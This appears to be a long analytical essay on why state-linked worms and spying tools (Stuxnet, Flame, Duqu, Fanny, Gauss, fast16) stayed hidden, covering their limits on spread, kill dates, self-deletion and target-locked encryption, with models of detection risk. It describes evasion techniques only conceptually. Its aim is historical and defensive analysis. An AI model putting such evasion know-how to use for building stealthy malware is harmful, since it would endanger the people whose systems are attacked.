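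The new shortcut flaw cannot fully explain this success. The April version was almost identical, and when the attackers infected Behpajooh with it in May, it hardly spread. Symantec suggested that the March infection might have begun in a department with looser security, or that the samples were unrepresentative. Chance contact with a large company could explain the difference too. The May infection also had much less time to spread, because analysts found the worm only 35 days later.

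The samples are a poor guide to how many computers each copy infected. Symantec's infection map shows mostly single lines, in which one computer infects one other. The limits built into the worm explain some of this, but Symantec thought the main reason was that so few samples had been recovered, since a branch is missing from the map if nobody sent in a sample from it. Samples from 2009 are also scarce, which may mean that the first version spread slowly or that newer versions had replaced it by the time anyone looked.

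The total was much larger than 12,000. From 20 July 2010 Symantec monitored traffic between infected computers and the worm's control servers, and by 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60 percent of them in Iran. This count omits computers that could not reach the servers. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* traces all 100,000 to the same ten infections, which is plausible, but the records show this only for the 12,000.

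Stuxnet was still a slow worm by the standards of Code Red. Suppose it grew from one computer to 5,000 in 75 days, which fits Kaspersky's description. With exponential growth, that gives

K = ln(5,000)/75 ≈ 0.11 per day

The number of infected computers then doubles about every six days. Code Red's K was 1.8 per hour, nearly 400 times as high, which doubles the number every 23 minutes.

### How VirusBlokAda found it

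One victim came close to discovering the worm eleven months early. On 22 July 2009, about two weeks after the worm infected Neda, an engineer there wrote to a Siemens user forum under the name Behrooz. Zetter recounts that all the company's PCs were producing the same error in a Step 7 file. The engineer suspected a virus that spread by flash drive, because a clean computer developed the fault after receiving files on a flash drive but not on a CD or DVD. The engineer was right, but virus scans found nothing, and there is no sign that the discussion ever solved the problem.

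Signs also appeared at Natanz, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency noticed in January 2010 that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate. The inspectors did not know why, and apparently neither did the Iranian technicians.

Stuxnet was discovered in June 2010 because some ordinary computers in Iran kept crashing and restarting, and somebody called in VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus. *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011) credits the discovery to Sergey Ulasen, who later joined Kaspersky. *Experts Warn of New Windows Shortcut Flaw* (Krebs on Security, 2010) reports that on 17 June the company found two samples that could infect a fully updated Windows 7 computer as soon as a user viewed an infected drive.

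VirusBlokAda also noticed the Realtek signatures and wrote to Realtek on 24 June, but received no answer. On 16 July, Microsoft published a warning about the shortcut flaw, and Verisign revoked the certificate it had issued to Realtek. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw on 2 August.

VirusBlokAda found Stuxnet 359 days after the first infection. The worm may have stayed hidden for up to four weeks longer, because Symantec dates VirusBlokAda's report to the day of the find, while Microsoft's public warning came a month later. But the 359 days cover the whole 1.x series. The samples VirusBlokAda found used the shortcut flaw, so they belonged to one of the 2010 versions, which had been spreading for at most 86 days.

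The attackers made the 2010 versions both more infectious and more conspicuous, so the record cannot show which change did more to expose the worm. More infected computers meant more chances of a crash that somebody would investigate, and the March version was apparently the most widespread. The 2010 versions were also more interesting to analysts who had a sample. Langner thinks their many exploits would have alerted even the least vigilant antivirus researcher.

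Before anyone knew what the worm was, Symantec's products were already catching at least some copies, which they labelled a generic "Trojan Horse" until the company gave the worm its own name on 13 July. It took until 6 August, 50 days after VirusBlokAda found the worm, for Symantec to report that it could hide code on a PLC. Langner later found the best evidence of the target in the code for the old valve attack, which the attackers had left in the new versions but switched off.

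### The dispute over its escape

A popular account that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz by accident comes from *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article based on 18 months of interviews with unnamed American, European and Israeli officials and with outside experts. According to the article, officials told President Obama that an error in the code had let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later went online, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant and began copying itself around the world. One official suspected that Israel had modified the code, but Sanger could not establish who had introduced the error.

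In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said "we had it backward" about the Times's initial belief that intelligence officials released the worm outside the plant in the hope that it would get in.

The infection records fit better with the theory that Sanger gave up. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that Liam O Murchu, who co-wrote the dossier, concluded that every infection originated outside Natanz. The largest branch began at Behpajooh and spread to another company's network a month later. If Kaspersky identified that network correctly, the worldwide outbreak can be explained without an escape from Natanz.

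Langner also points out that an infected PLC holds only the sabotage code, not the part of the worm that infects Windows, so a laptop could not have caught Stuxnet from the centrifuge controls. This rules out the route that the officials described, but the engineer's laptop could still have caught the worm from another computer or a drive at the plant.

The claim that Stuxnet spread over the internet is doubtful too. Schneier's *Another Stuxnet Post* quotes the software engineer Larry Constantine, who pointed out that the worm had no means of spreading that way and that its infections clustered among companies with business ties. Constantine also said that Stuxnet was never widespread, which is hard to reconcile with 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries. Some of the confusion may come from VPN connections, which carry local traffic over the internet.

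Part of Sanger's account could still be true, because the records are incomplete. They show where each known chain of infection started, but they come only from samples that somebody sent to an antivirus company. A chain could have entered Natanz from a contractor, left on a laptop and continued elsewhere without appearing in those samples. The officials may also have been right that somebody had changed the code. The 2010 versions did contain a powerful new way to spread through removable drives, and someone who knew of that change and then heard of an outbreak might well have connected the two.

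There is another reason to be cautious about the officials' chronology. Sanger reports that a further version of the worm disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges within weeks of the discovery in 2010, but Zetter writes that the number of working centrifuges fell by 984, exactly six cascades of 164, between June and November 2009. These could be two separate events, but the records contain no new infection by the attackers after May 2010, and Symantec's samples include no version built after April.

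Langner rejects the accident explanation and argues that the attackers expected the worm to spread beyond its target and accepted the risk of exposure. Every infected computer that could reach the control servers reported its name, its address and whether it had the Siemens software. The attackers could therefore watch the worm reach outsiders, and perhaps learn about the contractors' other clients or even about secret nuclear sites. Langner also suggests that exposure had a benefit, because it showed the world what such a weapon could do, but he considers it a stretch to say that the attackers wanted to be discovered.

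The worm's reports to the servers are good evidence that the attackers expected it to reach some outsiders, but not that they expected 100,000 infections. If they no longer cared about exposure, it is odd that they kept a limit on each drive, a 21-day rule and a kill date, and that the 2010 versions did more than the first to hide files on drives. Kaspersky blamed errors or design flaws for the spread and thought the attackers had lost control. In an earlier comment on Sanger's article, The Langner Group had itself called the spread a "non-anticipated side effect of a design feature". That earlier view seems to fit the evidence better. The attackers probably accepted that the worm would reach some outsiders and misjudged how many.

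By the time the attackers knew, they had no reliable way to stop the worm. They could send updates to infected computers that had internet access, but they could not remove the sabotage code from a PLC. In August 2010 Iran blocked connections to the control servers, and the attackers soon lost control of the servers' addresses outside Iran too. Their only remaining means of stopping the worm was the kill date, then 22 months away.

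## Flame, Gauss, Duqu and Fanny: spying tools that limited their own spread

The attackers behind Stuxnet 1.x could not call the worm back once it had spread too far. Four spying tools with ties to Stuxnet had other kinds of limits. Flame and Duqu copied themselves only when their operators told them to. Fanny, a worm that spread on USB drives, carried a counter that ended each chain of infections. Gauss, which may not have been a worm, carried a payload that would decrypt only on its target.

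| | Earliest known activity | Public identification | Time hidden | Known or estimated infections | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanny | July 2008 (build date) | February 2015 | 6½ years | 11,200 addresses, years after release | Counter in each copy |
| Flame | February or March 2010 | 28 May 2012 | 2 years and 3 months | 5,000 to 6,000 | Operators' commands |
| Duqu | April 2011 | 18 October 2011 | 6 months | 50 to 60 | Operators' commands, 30-day expiry |
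| Gauss | September 2011 | August 2012 | 11 months | 2,500 | Payload locked to its target |

The infection figures for Flame, Duqu and Gauss come from Kaspersky's *Gauss*, the company's main technical report on that tool. The Flame and Duqu figures are estimates, since Kaspersky's own products had found only about 700 Flame and 20 Duqu infections. The 2,500 for Gauss counts only the infections those products found, so the true number was probably higher.

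### Flame: operators who chose when to copy

Kaspersky's *The Flame* describes a toolkit of about 20 modules that recorded keystrokes, screenshots and conversations near the computer's microphone. Most of the known victims were in the Middle East. Flame could copy itself across a local network when an operator commanded it, within limits set in a configuration file. Most of its copying routines also counted their attacks and stopped at a fixed number. Its two modules for infecting USB drives seemed to be switched off in the samples Kaspersky had.

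According to Kaspersky, Flame's operators kept the number of infected computers roughly constant. They infected several dozen, looked through the stolen data, uninstalled Flame from the computers that didn't interest them, and started on a new batch. In effect they held the reproduction number near 1, where a worm can't stay for long unless operators keep adjusting its spread.

The constant level may not have been very low. Kaspersky's later announcement, *New investigation points to three new Flame-related malicious programs*, reports that a single Flame server received data from more than 5,000 infected machines in one week. Some of those machines may have carried one of the related programs instead, but if they all carried Flame, either nearly every victim in Kaspersky's estimate was active that week or the estimate was too low. Even so, Flame was far less widespread than Stuxnet, for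 which Kaspersky's comparable estimate was more than 300,000 infections.

The start date is uncertain too. Flame's developers gave its files false dates such as 1992 and 1995. Kaspersky at first saw no major similarities with Stuxnet and thought most of Flame had been developed no earlier than 2010. It then discovered that the 2009 version of Stuxnet contained a module built on the Flame platform, so some of the code was older than the first known infections, and the time in the table is a minimum.

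Flame had no kill date, but its operators could send a module that uninstalled it and deleted its traces. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center notes a report from 8 June 2012, eleven days after Kaspersky's publication, that some of the control servers had sent infected computers a "suicide" command. Security companies already had samples by then, so the command could not make Flame secret again, but it could destroy evidence of which computers it had infected. *Flame / Flamer /Skywiper* (2012), published that same week by the German security company G DATA, concluded that nobody would ever know for certain how many victims there were, because Flame erased itself so efficiently.

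The removal may not have ended the project. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the research on it, lists a 2019 report by Guerrero-Saade and Silas Cutler called *Flame 2.0*.

### Duqu: thirty days unless told to stay

CrySyS Lab, a security research group at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, found Duqu at a European organisation and alerted Symantec on 14 October 2011. Symantec published its report, *W32.Duqu*, four days later. Both groups found that Duqu closely resembled Stuxnet, and Symantec concluded that whoever wrote Duqu had access to Stuxnet's source code. Duqu collected passwords, screenshots and documents, some of them from companies that make industrial systems, but unlike Stuxnet it had no code for attacking industrial equipment.

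Duqu spread inside networks, but Symantec wrote that it "does not self-replicate". The attackers used passwords they had recorded on one computer to copy Duqu to another and start it there. Because they directed each copy, Duqu falls outside the usual definition of a worm. Flame is a borderline case for the same reason.

A newly infected computer could receive commands through the computer that had infected it. This let the attackers reach machines without internet access, and only one computer on a network needed to contact an outside server.

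By default, Duqu removed itself after 30 days (an early edition of Symantec's *W32.Duqu* gave 36), but the attackers could extend this by sending a small additional module. Flame, by contrast, stayed on a computer until somebody ordered its removal. Symantec pointed out that Duqu's default helped the attackers because, if they lost their servers, the remaining copies would still remove themselves.

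On 18 October, the day of the first publication, Symantec's researchers saw a server send out three new modules, one of which extended Duqu's life. Two days later the attackers wiped the servers. A copy that had just begun its 30 days then would have deleted itself by 19 November unless it had received an extension.

Symantec confirmed Duqu infections in eight countries, at what it called six possible organisations. It could trace some infections only as far as an internet provider, so the number of organisations may differ. In its archive of submitted files, it found evidence of an attack in April 2011, six months before it published its report. The oldest driver has a build date of 3 November 2010. If the attackers used it straight away, Duqu stayed hidden for eleven and a half months.

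Iranian officials may have noticed Duqu much earlier than anyone in Europe. In April 2011 they announced an attack by a program they called Stars, and Symantec thought this might have been Duqu. If it was, a victim had found the tool within weeks of its first recorded use, but outside researchers did not identify it from the announcement.

### Fanny: a counter that ended each chain

Kaspersky attributed Fanny to the Equation group, its name for the most sophisticated spying group it had seen. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* says the worm gathered information about targets in the Middle East and Asia, and that some victims apparently received more capable tools later. Fanny could therefore spread fairly widely while its operators kept their better tools for the computers they cared about most.

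Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* describes how the Fanny worm limited its own spread. Each copy carried a counter that fell by one with every successful infection along the chain. When the counter reached its minimum, the worm cleaned the USB drive and stopped spreading. Fanny's infection chains therefore had a maximum length, unlike those of Stuxnet 1.x.

A limit of this kind guarantees that the outbreak ends, but not that it stays small. If each infection causes R others on average and a chain can run for G generations after the first computer, the expected total is

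1 + R + R² + … + R^G = (R^(G+1) − 1)/(R − 1)

With R = 3, five generations give only 364 infections, while ten give about 89,000, as in the Stuxnet example. Kaspersky did not publish the counter's starting value. The counter occupied a single byte, so it could have started as high as 255, which would not limit the spread in practice at R = 3.

Years after Fanny's release, Kaspersky took over the address of the worm's control server and recorded connections from more than 11,200 different internet addresses in five months. About 59 percent were in Pakistan, 16 percent in Indonesia and 14 percent in Vietnam. Kaspersky guessed from the number of remaining infections that there might have been as many as 50,000 in 2009. Counting addresses can overstate the number of infected computers because a computer's address can change, as with KaZaA, but it also misses computers with no internet connection,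 which Fanny was designed to explore.

The counter stopped Fanny from spreading but did not remove it from the computers it had already infected. Thousands of these computers were still trying to connect to the server long after the operation had presumably ended.

Defenders had Fanny almost from the start. Its build date is 28 July 2008, and Kaspersky had a sample by that December. Kaspersky's products detected the file under a generic name. During the research into Stuxnet in 2010, analysts noticed that an earlier program had used the same shortcut flaw as Stuxnet, but they took it for part of Zlob, a large family of ordinary criminal malware, and few people paid attention. Softpedia's *Fanny Worm Has Been Freely Available for Download for Almost Five Years* found that anyone could have downloaded a sample from 13 July 2010 onward.

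Code that Fanny shared with other tools finally exposed it. In 2014 Kaspersky wrote a detection rule for a library of exploits that the Equation group used, and the rule flagged the old worm. Analysts then saw that Fanny had used two zero-days that later appeared in Stuxnet. One was the shortcut flaw, and the other gave the worm full control of a computer it had infected.

Kaspersky thinks Fanny's developers wanted people to mistake it for common malware. One component imitated the behaviour of an ordinary criminal program, apparently so that an automated system would label it as one and nobody would look further. This motive is an inference from the code, but it fits what happened. Detection did the operation little visible harm for six years because nobody understood what the security products had detected.

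### Gauss: a payload that analysts could not open

Gauss stole passwords and browser data, including customers' login details for several Lebanese banks. Kaspersky had counted roughly 2,500 infected computers by 31 July 2012, including 1,660 in Lebanon, 483 in Israel and 261 in the Palestinian Territory. It thought the true total might be in the tens of thousands.

Nobody knew how Gauss reached these computers. Kaspersky found no self-copying code in it, but said the large number of infections might mean there was a worm module it had not seen. The locations of the infections suggest that any such module limited its spread. If Gauss had spread on USB drives as freely as Stuxnet, it should have turned up in much larger numbers elsewhere.

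Gauss put a spying program on USB drives. When somebody plugged an infected drive into another computer, the program collected information and saved it to the drive, but did not install Gauss on that computer. After 30 runs, the program removed itself and left only the collected data. A companion Q&A page, also titled *Gauss*, says this kept the drives from circulating long enough for somebody to detect them. If the program ran once every working day, it would remove itself in six weeks, but it would stay on a drive that nobody used.

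Some versions of this program also carried the encrypted payload. Malware often encrypts part of itself, but it usually has to include the key to run, so an analyst can find the key or wait for the program to decrypt itself. Gauss did not contain the key and had to build it from text on the target computer.

Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how this worked. The program took two pieces of text from the computer's configuration, an entry from the list of folders that Windows searches for programs and the name of a folder where programs are installed. It added a fixed random value and put the result through a hash function 10,000 times. A hash function turns any text into a short number that can't practically be turned back into the text. If the final number matched one stored in the file, the program had found its target, and it used the same two pieces of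 text to make the key. If not, it did nothing with the payload.

An analyst can read all these instructions and see the stored number without knowing what text produces it. The only general way to find the text is to guess it. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success. Its one clue was that the folder's name had to begin with an unusual character, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the sign "~".

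How hard the guessing is depends mostly on the length of that name. Suppose it has eight letters from the 28-letter Arabic alphabet, and that there are only 1,000 candidates for the other piece of text. The number of hash calculations is then

28⁸ × 1,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸

A computer that does a billion calculations a second would need about 120 years for the search, and a thousand of them would need about six weeks. With twelve letters, the thousand computers would need more than 70,000 years. Knowing which programs a likely target uses would therefore help more than extra computing power. Kaspersky published data from four samples, each with different random values, so a guesser has to repeat the work for each one. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the stored numbers whether the samples had the same target.

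Nobody is publicly known to have decrypted the payload in the fourteen years since, though an intelligence agency or the target could have done so without saying so. The AI models that shortened the analysis of fast16 would be less useful here, because the fast16 file contained everything an analyst needed. Kaspersky noted that the encrypted part was large enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment, but size alone is poor evidence of what it does.

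Even decrypting the payload might not identify the target. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, Kaspersky's Schouwenberg says the payload would not directly reveal the configuration it was looking for. That is true if somebody recovers the key itself, but somebody who guessed the two pieces of text would learn the name of a program folder on the target, though not necessarily who owned the computer.

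The blog post *On Gauss* (2012) presumes that Gauss's designers had learned from Stuxnet, whose unprotected code let researchers identify the systems it targeted. That seems likely, although no one has confirmed it. Attackers kept using the method after Gauss. MITRE's *Execution Guardrails* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, calls it environmental keying and lists later users, including the hacking group APT41.

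The lock hid the payload's purpose but not Gauss itself. It even attracted attention, because Kaspersky publicly asked cryptographers for help. A target could also have disabled the payload without knowing it existed, simply by renaming or removing the folder.

### Operators need a channel

Fanny's counter and the 30-run limit on a Gauss drive worked even on computers that never went online, and they worked the same way regardless of how the operation was going. Flame's operators could drop uninteresting victims, and Duqu's could keep useful ones, but only while the infected computers could connect to the operators.

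Keeping that contact open took many servers and domains that somebody might find. Flame used about 100 internet domains, which its operators had registered under some 20 false identities. A mistake by the attackers on one of its servers let Kaspersky learn about the 5,000 machines. Duqu's attackers deleted their server logs with a special tool but overlooked the administrator's mailbox and fragments of older logs. Symantec used these to work out that the server was only forwarding traffic to another machine. Kaspersky eventually gained control of Fanny's server address.

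Operators can also lose or abandon the channel they use to send commands. Gauss's servers went offline in July 2012, while Kaspersky was still studying it, and the copies on infected computers then lay dormant. Duqu had an expiry date, so by default it removed itself without needing a command. Fanny partly made up for the lack of a direct connection by using a hidden area on USB drives to carry commands to isolated computers and bring data back. Kaspersky called this method extremely slow.

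Among these four tools, the more tightly controlled ones did not stay hidden longer. Duqu had the fewest infections and stayed hidden for the shortest time, while Fanny, which had a counter and perhaps tens of thousands of infections, stayed hidden longest. Four cases are too few to conclude that control was useless, especially since researchers knew more by the time some of the tools appeared. Fanny appeared two years before Stuxnet was discovered, and Duqu and Gauss appeared after researchers had learned from Stuxnet what to look for.

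### How far the search for Stuxnet's relatives exposed them

CrySyS Lab does not say that such a search led it to Duqu. It came across suspicious software at one organisation and analysed it thoroughly because it resembled Stuxnet. Knowledge of Stuxnet probably explains why Duqu's importance was clear within days of Symantec receiving a sample, but not why somebody found it.

Kaspersky found Flame while looking for another program, nicknamed Wiper, that was destroying data in the Middle East. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had asked for the search. Kaspersky had no evidence that the two programs were connected. Iran's computer emergency team and CrySyS Lab described Flame under other names. CrySyS Lab's *sKyWIper (a.k.a. Flame a.k.a. Flamer)* (2012) says the lab joined the analysis in May 2012, using information from unnamed parties. Several groups were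 examining Flame that month, so it would probably have become public soon even without Kaspersky's search.

Gauss is the clearest example of a tool discovered through its resemblance to related malware. After publishing on Flame, Kaspersky kept looking for similar components and found Gauss in June 2012. Its analysts had initially ignored the first module because many antivirus products already detected it. They noticed how much Gauss had in common with Flame only after more modules turned up, some of them undetected.

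Kaspersky had suggested in May that the attackers ran Flame alongside Stuxnet and Duqu so that one project could continue if defenders discovered another. If that was the plan, shared code undermined it, because it led investigators from Flame to Gauss within weeks. Shared code also exposed Fanny, through its ties to the Equation group. Researchers investigating Stuxnet had found Fanny in 2010 but set it aside.

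## How long the slow and selective worms stayed hidden, and what exposed them

Investigators found Stuxnet 1.x because computers crashed, and they found Fanny and Gauss because both shared code with other tools. The table lists all seven real cases in order of release. Flame, Duqu and Gauss are worms only in a loose sense, but each had the kind of limit that might keep a worm hidden.

| Program | First release or build | First sample held | Public identification | Time hidden | Known victims | Main limit | What exposed it |
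|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | August 2005 (build) | Probably October 2016 | April 2026 | 20 years 8 months | None identified | One organisation's network | A search through old files |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | By November 2007 | November 2007 | February 2013 | At least 5 years 3 months | Unknown | Step 7 projects only, kill date | Study of samples of later versions |
| Fanny | July 2008 (build) | December 2008 | February 2015 | 6½ years | 11,200 addresses | Counter in each copy | A detection rule for shared code |
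| Stuxnet 1.x | June 2009 | Unclear | June 2010 | 359 days | About 100,000 computers | Limits per drive, kill date | Crashing computers |
| Flame | By July 2009 | July 2009 | May 2012 | At least 2 years 10 months | 5,000 to 6,000 (estimate) | Operators' commands | A search for another program |
| Duqu | By April 2011 | Possibly April 2011 | October 2011 | At least 6 months | 50 to 60 (estimate) | Operators' commands, 30-day expiry | An investigation at one victim |
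| Gauss | About September 2011 | Before June 2012 | August 2012 | About 11 months | 2,500 computers | Payload locked to its target | Resemblance to Flame |

The worms stayed hidden for between six months and more than twenty years, with Flame in the middle at nearly three years. Even Duqu went undetected for far longer than the first version of Code Red, which eEye identified in five days.

The figures for Stuxnet 0.5, Flame and Duqu are lower bounds, because nobody knows when the attackers first used them. The figure for Flame has grown since Kaspersky's first report, which could confirm its use only from early 2010. AT&T Cybersecurity's *How old is Flame* (2012) found that VirusTotal had received one Flame component on 29 July 2009. CrySyS Lab thought Flame might have been active for five to eight years or longer.

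The times that fast16 and Fanny stayed hidden are measured from their build dates. If those dates are false, the minimum times, measured from the earliest samples, are still about nine and a half years for fast16 and a little over six for Fanny. The fast16 minimum depends on the disputed upload date. HackingPassion's *fast16 pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage* also gives that date as October 2016.

We know most exactly how long Stuxnet 1.x stayed hidden, because each copy kept a log of its infections. Zetter, in the article on fast16, says Stuxnet went undetected for three years, but that figure treats both generations as one operation that began in 2007. Kaspersky (2012) dates the start of Gauss to August or September 2011, while Kaspersky's summary dates the first known infections to September or October.

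### Most of the time passed after somebody had a copy

Defenders or a public archive held samples of the four longest-hidden programs for much of the time they stayed hidden. They had a sample of fast16 for nearly half of its two decades in hiding, and one of Fanny for all but the first five months. For Stuxnet 0.5 and Flame, the first sample is also the earliest firm evidence that the program was in use.

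It is harder to tell how long Stuxnet 1.x stayed hidden. Symantec lists the "earliest Stuxnet sample seen" under June 2009, but the attackers built the first 1.x version that month, so the date may be when the sample was built rather than when somebody received it. The Anubis archive had a Stuxnet file about a month before the public discovery.

Limiting how a worm spreads can delay the first sample, but not always for long. Stuxnet 0.5 could spread only through one company's project files. If it entered Natanz around September 2007, as de Volkskrant reported, somebody submitted a copy to a scanning service within about two months.

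Only fast16 seems to have stayed out of malware collections for years. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the limits on its spread kept it hidden, because nobody knows how many networks it entered. A worm used only once, in one building, might have left no sample even without a rule restricting which addresses it could spread to.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose each infected machine has the same independent chance p of exposing the worm, perhaps because it crashes or because somebody sends a strange file to an antivirus company. The worm stays hidden only if no machine exposes it, so the chance that it is still hidden after n infections is

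(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Nobody has measured p, the chance that any one infected machine exposes the worm. If p is 1 in 10,000, a worm on 50 machines has a 99.5 percent chance of staying hidden, and a worm on 100,000 machines has a chance of about 0.005 percent. The chance is 50 percent at about 6,900 machines.

This version ignores how long each infection lasts. A machine that carries a worm for five years has more chances to crash or to get new antivirus software than one that carries it for a week. So let h be the chance of exposure per machine per month, and let E be the total number of machine-months, meaning the number of infected machines added up over every month. The chance of staying hidden is then

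e^(−hE)

If h is 1 in 10,000, the odds of discovery are even after about 6,900 machine-months, which could be 6,900 machines for one month or 50 machines for eleven and a half years.

The effect of slowness depends on how E grows. A worm that starts on one machine and grows exponentially at spread rate K has accumulated

E = (e^(Kt) − 1)/K

machine-months after t months. At K = 1.8 per month, it reaches even odds of discovery after 5.2 months, when it is on about 12,500 machines. At half that speed it takes 9.7 months, but by then it is on only about 6,200 machines. Going slower gives the worm's author more time before discovery but fewer machines when discovery comes.

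Restricting a worm to a small set of targets lowers its total risk of exposure, provided that it doesn't stay on them forever, whereas spreading slowly postpones the risk. A worm confined to a laboratory with 200 computers adds at most 200 machine-months each month, however fast it spreads, and takes nearly three years to reach even odds of exposure. If it also stops and erases itself after two years, it accumulates at most 4,800 machine-months, and the chance that no infected machine ever exposes it is about 62 percent.

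But the detection rate h varies between worms. On 19 July 2001, Code Red accumulated only about 3,500 machine-months because it had so little time. If h had been 1 in 10,000 per machine-month, the worm would have had a 70 percent chance of escaping notice that day, but people suspected it within hours because every infected machine was constantly sending out probes. Slower scanning therefore lowers h as well as delaying the spread, because each machine sends fewer probes. A worm that never scans has less to gain from slowing down.

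### Where the model fails

The known cases can't all have had the same h. Duqu had about 50 victims for six months, or 300 machine-months, before somebody exposed it. Gauss had roughly 27,500 machine-months, and Flame had about 170,000, assuming a steady 5,000 machines. Fanny had about 870,000, counting only the addresses that Kaspersky saw years later. Chance could easily make one program last ten times as many machine-months as another with the same h, but it is very unlikely to explain the nearly 3,000-fold gap between Duqu and Fanny.

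The choice of victims may explain some of the gap. Kaspersky thought Duqu had fewer than 50 targets, all very high-profile. An attacker who chooses a few important organisations may also be choosing those most likely to call in an expert.

Fanny fits the model worst. If it reached 50,000 computers, as Kaspersky guessed, a p of 1 in 10,000 gives it less than a 1 percent chance of staying hidden. In one sense it didn't stay hidden, because Kaspersky's automatic systems detected and blacklisted it in December 2008. The model treats exposure as one event, but somebody has to obtain a copy of the worm and then somebody has to understand it. The number of infected machines mainly affects how soon somebody obtains a copy.

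It may also affect the second a little. Antivirus companies receive far more files than people can examine, and a file that turns up once is easier to ignore than one found on thousands of computers. This could have helped fast16 and Stuxnet 0.5, but it can't have helped Fanny much.

The assumption of independence is also wrong, because infected machines often share a network and the same few administrators. At Neda, an engineer suspected a virus because every PC in the company showed the same error. One PC with that error would have looked like an ordinary fault. But on a network where nobody investigates faults, the hundredth infected machine adds almost no risk of discovery.

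Finding one copy can also expose every similar copy, including copies of other programs. Kaspersky's *Lessons learned from Flame, three years later* (2015) recounts that code similar to Flame's led the company to Gauss and to a smaller program called miniFlame. For programs that share code, n should therefore include infections by the whole family. Stuxnet 0.5 may have been on very few computers, but its secrecy also depended on its successors staying hidden on the 100,000 computers they infected.

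Finally, a worm can be discovered from an archived copy even after the last infected machine is clean, though the model assumes that the risk of discovery ends then. SentinelLABS was looking for the earliest advanced Windows malware with a built-in Lua engine, a feature it knew from Flame and other spying tools, when it found fast16. Its researchers searched collections from the mid-2000s for the traces that Lua leaves in a program. The file they found looked unremarkable at first, and finding it did not depend on anything going wrong on an infected computer.

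The model needs a separate term for archived samples. If the chance that somebody recognises a sample is q each year, it stays unrecognised for y years with probability (1 − q)^y. With q at 10 percent, a sample has a 37 percent chance of lasting nine and a half years, as the fast16 file did. A kill date does not affect q, which probably rises as new rules and AI-assisted analysis make old files easier to examine.

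### Other explanations for the secrecy

Schneier (2012) wrote in *Flame* that the program did not spread automatically, "certainly" so that its controllers could target it better and "evade detection longer". That motive is reasonable, but it is harder to establish whether the restraint worked.

The two generations of Stuxnet provide the best evidence that limiting a worm's spread helped it stay hidden. They had the same main target and probably the same sponsors. The version that spread only through project files stayed hidden for at least five years, while the versions that spread through drives and networks stayed hidden for less than one year. Within the 1.x series, the 2009 version circulated for nine months without public notice, but the more infectious 2010 versions led to discovery within three months.

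The comparison is not clean, though, because the later versions were also more conspicuous to anyone who examined a sample.

The other cases support the claim less well. Among the five programs with known or estimated victim counts, those that stayed hidden longer mostly had more victims, and Stuxnet 1.x is the only clear exception. This is partly because a program that runs longer has more time to infect computers. But if infecting few computers were the main reason these programs stayed hidden, Duqu should have stayed hidden longer than Fanny, which had more victims.

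Some of these programs may have stayed hidden because their victims had few defenders. fast16 checked for security products, which normally kept it off the better-protected computers. Most of Fanny's known victims were in South and Southeast Asia, whereas Duqu also had victims in Europe, where a specialist laboratory found it. This explanation fits the difference in how long Duqu and Fanny stayed hidden better than the number of victims does. It can't explain the difference between the two generations of Stuxnet, because both had victims in Iran.

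State resources also helped the worms stay hidden. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, plus other staff and a replica of the plant's equipment for testing. Flame's developers forged a certificate that let Flame pass for a genuine Windows update on a local network. However, Stuxnet 1.x had similar resources and stayed hidden for less than a year. All seven programs probably had government backing, so there is no restrained worm by an amateur to compare them with.

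Weak detection before 2010 explains a good deal of why these programs stayed hidden so long. The four that stayed hidden longest were all in use, or at least built, by the end of 2009, and the two that first appeared in 2011 lasted a year or less. Analysts of the time also had wrong ideas about what to look for. According to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure said that Flame had been seen and filed in 2010 and 2011 without anybody recognising it as a threat. At 20 megabytes, it looked like business software. Kaspersky thought its size, which had nothing to do with how it spread, was why it had escaped discovery for so long, because malware was normally small.

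These programs may also have stayed hidden because they caused little visible trouble. Crashes led to the discovery of Stuxnet 1.x, whereas victims of fast16 may have blamed their simulation software. Quiet behaviour is probably necessary for staying hidden a long time, but it doesn't guarantee it. Flame, Fanny, Duqu and Gauss all spied without damaging anything, and they stayed hidden for periods ranging from six months to six and a half years.

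Restraint probably helped Stuxnet 0.5 stay hidden longer, and it may have kept fast16 out of archives for a decade. The evidence suggests that Fanny and Flame stayed hidden more because analysts who had the files misjudged them.

### The worms missing from the record

All seven times come from programs that somebody eventually identified, and leaving out the worms that are still hidden can bias the average a great deal. Suppose many slow worms were released in 2008, and that each takes 20 years on average to be identified, with the same chance of discovery every year. By 2026, investigators would have found about 59 percent of them. The average concealment time of those would be

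20 − 18/(e^(18/20) − 1) ≈ 7.7 years

An observer who looked only at the known cases would put the average at well under half its true value.

The same problem weakens the argument about detection before 2010. Older programs have had more time to be found after hiding for many years. A worm released in September 2011 that hides for as long as fast16 did will not be found until May 2032. The short times for Duqu and Gauss may therefore reflect better detection, or they may stand out only because worms from 2011 that hide for longer have not been found yet.

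There is direct evidence that researchers have not found every tool. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* describes a survey by the security company ESET of 17 tools for reaching computers with no internet connection. Three of them were known only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents, which reportedly placed their use between 2013 and 2016. ESET's researchers found no samples of these three in the wild, so the survey would have missed them without the leak. Similarly, fast16 was known only from a 2017 leak of its name until researchers identified a sample.

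McDonald and colleagues thought it might be nearly impossible to obtain the versions of Stuxnet that are still missing. SentinelLABS suspects that collections already contain old samples of other important tools, which nobody has put in context. Nobody can estimate their number from seven known cases.

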